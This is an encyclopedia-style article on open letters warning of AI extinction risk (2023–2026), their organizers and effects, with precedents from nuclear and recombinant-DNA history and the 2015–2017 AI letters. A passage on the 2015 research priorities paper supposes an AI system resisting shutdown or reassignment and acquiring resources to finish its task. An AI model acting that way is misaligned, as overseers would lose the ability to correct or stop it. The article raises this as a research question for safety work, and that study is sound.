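# Open letters and expert statements warning of extinction risk from AI

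## What these letters and statements are, and the terms they use

Open letters and expert statements on extinction risk from AI are short public texts in which scientists, public figures and employees of AI companies warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all humans or escape human control. The five main ones appeared between March 2023 and November 2026. Two American nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), organized four of them, and employees of the leading AI companies signed the other. The texts run from a single sentence to about 600 words. Their signatories wanted different things, including a six-month pause, a prohibition, and tools for slowing down later if needed.

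### Basic terms

An open letter is addressed to a named audience but published for everyone to read, usually with a list of signatories, the people who have agreed to sign it. A statement also lists its signatories but often has no addressee. People use the two terms loosely. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, for example, is labeled "Open Letter" but consists of one sentence with no addressee.

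Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills all humans. "Existential risk" also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. The five texts differ in whether they mention extinction. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 does. The text that company employees signed in July 2026 refers to AI advancing beyond "our ability to understand or control" it, but does not use the word "extinction". None of the five gives a number for the risk.

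In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, superintelligence means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the statement, sets the threshold at "most" cognitive tasks, though its web copy is dated later than the launch. The difference matters for a proposed ban, because a system that beat every human at most kinds of intellectual work but failed at some would count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the statement's own page.

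Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but was far behind the most capable systems by 2026.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. A company might begin by having a model write code and run experiments. The resulting model would take over more of the research, including choosing what to try next, and its successor would take over still more. The worry is that each round would take less time than the one before, until people could no longer follow what the systems were doing or check them before the next round began. Whether the rounds would speed up like this is uncertain, because research also needs things that models can't produce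 by reasoning alone, such as chips to run experiments on.

### A pause, a prohibition and the means to slow down

A pause stops a named activity for a set time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Training is the stage at which developers build a model's abilities using large amounts of data, and a company can stop training new models while still selling old ones. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market.

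A prohibition has no end date and holds until someone shows that stated conditions are met. The signatories of October 2025 set two conditions: broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to lift the prohibition, whereas after a six-month pause training resumes unless someone acts to extend it. They did not specify who would judge the consensus or measure the buy-in, or at what point ordinary AI research becomes the development of superintelligence.

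Even supporters have disagreed about what to call this demand. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said in Hardin's release that it was only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the word "moratorium" in the heading of its announcement.

A request for the means to slow down is weaker than either, because someone who opposes any slowdown today could sign it without contradiction. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It argued that industry and governments may need more time, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to do it together. One such tool would be a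 reliable way to check that a rival has slowed down too.

Some news coverage has blurred this difference. ABC11's headline for a CNN wire story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the request for tools as a call to use them. Stan (2026) distinguished between the two in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

### The five main texts

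The table gives the latest signature count for each text and the date of that count. The figures for the pause letter and the superintelligence statement come from FLI's pages. The statement's separate site has shown a lower total, 71,390, which included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's pages date the statement to September 2025, but plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October.

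CAIS lists the signatories of its 2023 statement but gives no total. The only figure, more than 350, dates from the statement's launch and comes from HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, a digest of New York Times reporting. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the November 2026 statement had more than 1,000 signatories six days after publication.

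Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the employees' statement of July 2026, according to a report of 29 July 2026 on the Thai news site RYT9.

| Date | Text | Organizer | Length | Demand | Latest signature count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | FLI | About 600 words | AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; otherwise governments impose a moratorium | 31,810 (August 2026) |
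| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | CAIS | 22 words | Make reducing extinction risk from AI "a global priority"; no measure named | More than 350 (May 2023) |
| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | FLI | 30 words | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met | 134,015 (August 2026) |
| 28 July 2026 | Pacing statement | Frontier AI company employees, with Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | About 160 words | US government supports an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,171 (29 July 2026) |
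| 18 November 2026 | MisAnthropic Statement | CAIS | 69 words | "Reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power; no measure named | More than 1,000 (24 November 2026) |

The signature counts are a poor measure of relative support. Anyone could sign the pause letter, while the pacing statement was for employees of a few companies, so its 1,171 signatures may be the more surprising total.

### The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety

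Five people founded FLI in March 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. It makes research grants and lobbies in the United States and Europe, and has more than 35 full-time staff.

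Elon Musk provided the seed money for the first AI safety grant program at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to the institute's *Finances*. FLI counts more than 1,800 donations since then and takes no money from Big Tech. The best-known gift by far came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts it at $665.8 million. Part of it serves as an endowment. FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024 and took in $21.3 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Musk's early funding is relevant because he also signed the pause letter, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) named him first when describing who was behind it.

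CAIS is younger and smaller. Dan Hendrycks, its executive director, founded it in San Francisco in 2022 with Oliver Zhang. CAIS says its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. It does safety research, trains and equips other researchers, and argues for safety standards. Statements are a small part of that work. Its review of 2023 also describes a free computing cluster with about 200 users on 63 research projects, and a fellowship for a dozen philosophers (Center for AI Safety, 2023). According to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, CAIS had a budget of about $7.2 million in 2024, and its donors in 2025 included the charity Founders Pledge and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

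### Four ways a statement could have an effect

A signed letter or statement matters only if it changes what somebody believes, says or does. Judging by the organizers' own accounts of their aims, this could happen in four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

A statement can show outsiders what experts think. Few voters or legislators can judge a technical argument about controlling AI, but they can notice when the people who build it say they are afraid of it. Hendrycks gave this reason in 2023 in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, from the Australian broadcaster ABC, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". If statements work this way, people who have read one should rate experts' concern higher than similar people who have not. The effect should be largest among those who had assumed experts were unconcerned, and signatories with relevant expertise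 should have more influence than merely famous ones.

Opinion polls taken after publication are weak evidence of this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future, so a similar figure a month later would not have shown a change. Polls taken after the pause letter are also hard to interpret because OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before it, which gave people a separate reason to worry.

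A public list of signatories can also show experts what their colleagues think. Suppose that most researchers in a field are privately worried but each assumes that the others are not. A public list corrects the mistake, and everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it too, which would not be true of an anonymous survey sent round privately. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as the 2023 text was first called, uses the phrase, as does FLI's 2025 text. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, used it to explain why he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

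Common knowledge matters most where nobody wants to act alone. A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know that they would too, and that they all know this about one another. If a statement creates common knowledge, researchers' guesses about how worried their colleagues are should become more accurate, even if nobody becomes more worried. The next sign would be joint action across rival companies, of a kind that makes sense only for people who expect others to join them. Schulman wanted the labs to begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

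A researcher who knows that many colleagues share their fears may still keep quiet in front of a reporter, for fear of sounding like a crank or annoying an employer. CAIS introduced its 2023 statement by noting that people can find it hard "to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. In its launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, CAIS hoped to bring those risks further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in public without being dismissed as extremists. By the end of that year, it was claiming success. The report that HOLO summarized gives that claim some support, describing the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their concerns only in private.

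The sign to look for is a narrowing gap between what people say privately and publicly, especially among those with something to lose, such as junior employees and elected politicians. One later account suggests that the gap persisted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers still softened their language for the press while voicing fear to colleagues. This is one person's testimony, but the chief executives of both companies where Coxon had worked had signed the extinction statement more than three years earlier.

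Finally, signatories can put a specific demand before officials, one that names who should do what, by when or under what condition. Such a demand makes it harder to gather as many respected names as possible, which the other three ways require. Organizers get those names with consensus wording, a text cut down to the claim that the largest number of intended signatories accept. Hendrycks kept the 2023 statement to one sentence so that experts who disagreed on specifics could all sign it, but this also meant that a minister could agree with the statement and do nothing.

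When officials quote a statement, that is evidence that they noticed it. The Center for AI Safety reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded directly to its statement and that the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in a speech. Evidence that a demand worked would be harder to find. Officials would have to adopt a measure close to the one requested, after the request, without having already planned it. In its *2023 Annual Report* (2025), the Future of Life Institute credits no such measure to the pause letter, though it sees the letter's urgency reflected in strengthened EU rules, hearings in the US Congress, and a summit at Bletchley Park in England where 28 nations acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. None of these was a pause in training, and the European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, two years before the letter.

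The corresponding sign for the pacing statement would be American money or diplomacy going into ways of verifying a slowdown. The statement against Anthropic asks nothing of officials. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that CAIS timed it for the day before the company's shares began trading. Any effects would show first among investors, job applicants and customers.

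## Scientists' public warnings from 1945 to 1992

Since 1945, physicists, chemists and biologists have repeatedly signed warnings about dangers that they or their colleagues had made possible. Most of these warnings asked governments to act, with mixed results. One from 1974 asked other scientists to stop certain experiments, and they did. People who want AI companies to show restraint have often cited that case.

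### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

The two earliest appeals were secret. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the project that built the atomic bomb, wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) for the committee advising the US Secretary of War. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and that an arms race would start no later than the morning after its first use. They thought other nations might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

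Because of that forecast, they proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a country that had dropped such a weapon without warning would struggle to persuade anyone to trust it in a treaty banning the weapon. If the government thought international control was hopeless, they advised against even an early demonstration, because it would start the arms race sooner.

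James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington on 12 June. The government's own scientific advisers gave contrary advice in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), dated 16 June, which recognized an obligation to use the weapons to help save American lives. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the Interim Committee met on 21 June and reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb. The Franck Report did not become public until 1946, after military censors had inked out some passages.

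Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then tried a petition. The first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Harry Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people signed it, and Szilard rewrote it to broaden support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb, but only after it had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed this weaker version, eleven more than the first.

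Many of the seventy signers held junior posts, such as research assistant or technician. Someone later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks after the petition. Because neither text was public, no voter or newspaper could argue for either one while the decision was still open.

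### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash, 1955 to 1957

By 1955 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell released the next warning, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, at a London press conference on 9 July, about three months after the death of Albert Einstein, who had signed it. Nine of the eleven signatories already held Nobel Prizes.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955) warned of extinction in the strict sense. The signatories wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". They added that no expert called the worst results certain, but that the people who knew most were the gloomiest.

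The Russell-Einstein Manifesto urged governments to acknowledge that a world war could not further their purposes and to settle all disputes peacefully. Two of its eleven signatories added reservations in footnotes. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Communist, wanted the renunciation of war to apply to war as a means of settling differences between states. The American geneticist Hermann Muller wanted any reduction of armaments to be balanced.

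Governments did not renounce war, but scientists did hold the meeting that the signatories had called for. In 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War gathered at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's retreat in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes the two-year delay to organizational and political difficulties, of which political balance was the most perplexing. The meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) traces the first conference directly to the manifesto, which is believable because the manifesto had asked for such a meeting.

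### Linus Pauling's petition and the 1963 test ban

Linus Pauling, a chemist who had signed the manifesto, made a narrower request in *An Appeal by American Scientists* (1957), which urged an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. He argued that each test spread radioactive material that damaged people's health and would cause more children to be born with serious defects. He thought a deal was still feasible because only three countries had the weapons, and that it could be a first step toward disarmament.

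The appeal drew more than 2,000 positive replies within ten days, according to the US National Library of Medicine. President Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence". Pauling then circulated the appeal abroad, and in January 1958 he submitted it to the United Nations with 9,235 names, including his own. A newspaper report of June 1960, *Anti-Test Campaign*, describes how he refused to tell a Senate subcommittee who had helped him gather the names, because he expected reprisals against his helpers.

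In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It is hard to say how much Pauling's petition contributed to the treaty. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962.

Public opinion affected American policy. Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023) quotes Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that the government faced "an extremely difficult world opinion situation". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned him that the political losses from further tests would outweigh "the slight military gains". In 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing while they negotiated. But none of this shows that Pauling's petition had moved opinion. Fallout from an American test at Bikini had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat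 in 1954, three years before he wrote it, and instruments could detect radioactive debris far from any test site. Pauling and the fallout itself both helped to spread what the historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes as a "full-blown fallout scare" across the country.

Public opinion was also not enough to sustain the halt in testing. The talks failed, testing resumed in 1961, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association. Hamblin (2013), in *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, dates the start of serious negotiation to the Cuban missile crisis. Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, agrees that the crisis gave the talks new impetus, and also credits Cousins, a magazine editor who acted as a private go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Declassified documents collected by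 the National Security Archive indicate that pressure from allies also motivated the United States.

The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the test ban treaty better than Pauling's five-year-old petition does. His campaign more plausibly helped keep fallout a political issue, so that a test ban was already popular when leaders wanted to ease tensions after the crisis. That is a real contribution, but nobody can measure it.

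The treaty also gave Pauling less than he had asked for, since it left underground testing legal. Kenneth Thimann, a Harvard biologist who signed the petition, had told The Harvard Crimson that breaches of a test ban "could be readily observed". That was true of explosions in the air, but underground ones were harder to detect, and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three inspections a year when the United States wanted more. The three governments banned only the tests they could monitor from a distance, and underground testing became routine.

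### The Berg letter, 1974

The warning that did stop research came from molecular biology. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to make recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) by joining genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to bacterial genes. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June a microbiologist there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because the hybrid could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and that autumn postponed putting the hybrid into bacteria (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

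Two years later, the concern extended beyond one laboratory. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had found a much easier way to splice DNA. When Boyer described it at a conference in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. He brought six other scientists together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. Berg later recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

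The letter they drafted appeared in *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen and Boyer. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

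They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully a third kind of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria. The deferral of the first two kinds would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

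Some colleagues resented the statement. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, thought it pompous, and a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it look as if the Americans had banned his life's work. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, sent out a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions and pledging to stop his own experiments of the first type. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says that everyone observed it.

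### How the moratorium ended

About 150 scientists from 13 countries and 16 journalists attended a meeting at the Asilomar conference center in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Much of the program was ordinary science. On the second day Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on "biological containment", which meant designing bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of virus specialists worked overnight and had drafted a safer design by morning. The following evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described what courts might do to scientists whose experiments hurt someone. By Fredrickson's account, the lawyers' session made the participants more determined to finish the work themselves.

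On the last morning Brenner suggested testing support for a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." People all over the room raised their hands. Only four or five people opposed the full provisional statement, but they included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter seven months earlier. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

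The full NIH guidelines followed in July 1976. They assigned each class of experiment one of four levels of physical containment, from standard laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit, and one of three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Nobody at Asilomar had shown that the work was safe. Reassuring evidence about the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* led scientists to dismiss that hazard only in 1977, and the NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. The letter had called for either a better evaluation of the hazards or a method of containing them, and the conference chose containment. People who disagreed about how dangerous an experiment was could still agree on the type of laboratory it required.

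### Why biologists complied

The request was small, covering two types of experiment for seven months while the rest of molecular biology carried on. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on what AI safety could learn from the case, Grace (2015) found that the signatories had limited the list partly so that others would accept it. They also asked competitors to give up only what they were giving up themselves.

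The field was also small. The letter mentions only "several groups" planning to use the technique on new sources of DNA, and the leading researchers could fit into one conference hall. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that the field's small size made a voluntary consensus easier to reach. Many scientists also feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.

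The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold support from anyone who broke its guidelines. This explains why researchers followed the rules after Asilomar better than it explains why they observed the 1974 moratorium, which, as Grace points out, nobody enforced. Concern about funding may still have influenced them in 1974, since the academy had endorsed the letter and the letter asked the NIH to step in.

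Commercial interests had only begun to appear. Stanford applied for a patent on the splicing technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg believes the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research. A moratorium proposed three years later might have met much stronger resistance.

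The claim that the moratorium was "universally observed" can only apply to laboratories that outsiders could see. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to develop biological weapons in return for more funding, and those who came to Asilomar "played dumb". The organizers had kept weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. An activist group, Science for the People, wrote to the conference that biologists could not regulate this work wisely alone and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

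Watson came to regret the whole affair, and Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The feared hazards turned out to be minimal. Grace questions whether the same scientists would have halted a large part of their field if the danger had looked serious. Asilomar provides no evidence either way, because nobody asked them to halt that much research.

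### The World Scientists' Warning to Humanity, 1992

The last big warning before the AI letters was the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, which about 1,700 scientists, including most living Nobel laureates in the sciences, signed in November 1992. The physicist Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote the text. It covered many problems, including deforestation, species loss, climate change and population growth, and said that uncertainty "cannot excuse complacency or delay". The signatories wanted people to bring environmental damage under control, manage resources better, stabilize population, reduce poverty and give women equality.

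These aims were global and spanned decades, with no named official or deadline, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success. In 2017 more than 15,000 scientists signed a second warning, which reported that most of the problems had worsened, with the ozone layer as the main exception. Meanwhile, opponents of climate policy had also collected scientists' signatures, in the Oregon Petition.

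### How well the comparison with AI holds up

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" model of scientists governing themselves. Writers on AI use it to support quite different conclusions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on research, which fits the seven months of the moratorium. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites it to show that risky research can go ahead under careful controls without losing its benefits, which fits the decades after the moratorium.

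Grace judged the two risks about equally speculative, but recombinant DNA posed a more concrete danger, because a researcher could make a suspect organism right away with equipment already in the laboratory. She also noted in 2015 that eminent biologists had led the effort, whereas AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk. In 2023, however, heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.

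*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a wider survey from the Center on Long-Term Risk, found only six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI. Self-governance seemed more likely where the risk was salient, the field was small, the government seemed ready to intervene, and gatekeepers such as journals and respected scientists supported it.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) compare Asilomar with the Future of Life Institute, which held its own conference there in 2017 and published a set of AI principles. They point out that the biologists paused research before meeting to write rules, while the institute published its principles first and called for a pause six years later. Their main objection is that the Asilomar model lets the people who develop a technology decide what the public debate is about. Some of its founders also came to doubt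 the model. Many of the original organizers attended a meeting in 2000 that concluded the approach no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarized and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to regulate themselves.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because if a nuclear policy would fail for AI, it helps to know why.

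The biological analogy is probably weakest on commercial competition. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of one line of work and perhaps a publication or two. The pause letter asked companies to stop improving their main product while rivals were ready to take their customers. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI, possibly fewer than the laboratories that could splice DNA in 1974, but they have no common funder like the NIH, and weaker developers can catch up while the leaders wait.

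The biologists agreed to a pause despite disagreeing about the hazard, but the pause required little of them. The more people have to give up for a pause, the more certain they will want to be that the danger is real. Pauling's case suggests that a pause in AI training may also be hard to verify. Governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect from abroad, which included atmospheric tests but not underground ones, and a training run inside a data center seems more like an underground test.

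Berg's signatories and Szilard's had both helped create the technology they feared, as have many who signed the AI statements. Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments, but Szilard's group could only petition the president because the Army controlled the bombs. The company employees who signed the pacing statement in 2026 are mostly in the same position as Szilard's group. The chief executives who signed the extinction statement had control closer to that of Berg's group, but the statement did not commit them to stopping any of their work.

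## The first open letters on AI, 2015 to 2017

Between January 2015 and August 2017, thousands of AI researchers, company founders and others signed four public texts that the Future of Life Institute organized or hosted. In the two about AI in general, they called for more safety research and endorsed principles for developing the technology. In the other two, they asked governments to deal with autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They did not ask AI companies to slow down in any of the four.

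### The research letter of January 2015

About 70 researchers met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2 January 2015 for a three-day conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited no reporters because it wanted people to speak candidly, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) names FLI and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the funders.

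The letter that came out of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mostly optimistic. The signatories wrote that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable" and that people should learn how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", which they did not name. They recommended only more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They asked nothing of governments and did not mention extinction.

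Almost anyone in the field could accept the letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, reports that more than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. The total on the Future of Life Institute's page later reached 11,251. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who later took opposite sides on extinction risk, both signed.

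Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) came closer to the subject in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a longer paper that accompanied the letter. They began with near-term questions such as unemployment, liability for driverless cars, and how to prove that software meets its specification, and turned only later to machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They argued that if the chance of building such machines in the foreseeable future was "non-negligible", some research was worth paying for now, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They thought few researchers could confidently call the chance negligible. As a caution, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

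Russell and colleagues described how people might lose control of an AI system. A system that picks the actions most likely to complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or given a different task, since either would stop it from finishing. It also has a reason to acquire resources, which help with almost any task. They presented both problems as research topics. They mostly quoted other people on superintelligence, including an earlier panel of AI researchers that had reported "overall skepticism" about runaway self-improvement.

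### The complaint that the letter fed fear

Journalists made the letter sound much more alarming than it was. Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, complained of headlines such as "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence". Bart Selman of Cornell, who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm such fears. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna was alarmed that the coverage focused almost entirely on superintelligence. Popular Science blamed reporters who had interviewed nobody involved and reused old quotations from Musk and Hawking.

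On 15 January Musk announced $10 million for research grants that FLI would administer, and said in a video that there were scenarios where "recovery of human civilization does not occur". Popular Science soon added a note to its article admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. The letter's consensus wording had allowed Selman and Musk to sign the same text with very different fears in mind. Some signatories did fear the doomsday scenarios that reporters had wrongly attributed to the letter itself.

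Littman thought FLI was at fault too. He called the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction", because runaway growth in machine intelligence would hit limits. Faster chips cost ever more to manufacture, physics restricts how quickly a transistor can work, and many of the problems that people associate with intelligence probably have no fast, exact solution. People manage, he wrote, because they "cheat" by using simplified mental models. But machines can use simplified models too, and he did not show that the physical limits lie near the human level. Selman likewise doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, which they since have. Littman also wanted attention to go to nearer dangers, such as trading algorithms that crash the economy, and this point does not depend on any forecast.

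The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the same complaint when it gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse (ITIF 2016). They had won 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees, which also included advocates of a ban on "killer robots." The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and would erode support for AI research.

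Two of the research letter's signatories replied before the vote was over, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015). They argued that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so work should start long before anyone needed the answers. They denied wanting to slow AI down, and said that progress was more likely to be slowed by a failure that dented public confidence, which safety research would help to prevent. They added that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the debate, including a billion dollars for OpenAI. Atkinson's fear for funding proved groundless, but by 2023 Tegmark's institute was asking labs to pause their largest training runs.

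Musk's grants are the clearest result of the research letter, as they funded some of the research its signatories had asked for. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) said the money was meant to implement the letter's call. But Musk had attended the Puerto Rico conference and may have decided on the gift before the letter came out.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, claims more broadly that activism in 2015 helped shape the terms of debate about safe and beneficial AI, and later the ethical principles that governments adopted. Belfield worked at the Cambridge center that Tallinn had co-founded, so this is partly an insider's assessment.

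### The Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its next conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. More than 100 people attended, and the meeting produced the 23 statements in FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The principles have gathered 5,720 signatures. An encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others as signatories, including Musk, Hawking and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union.

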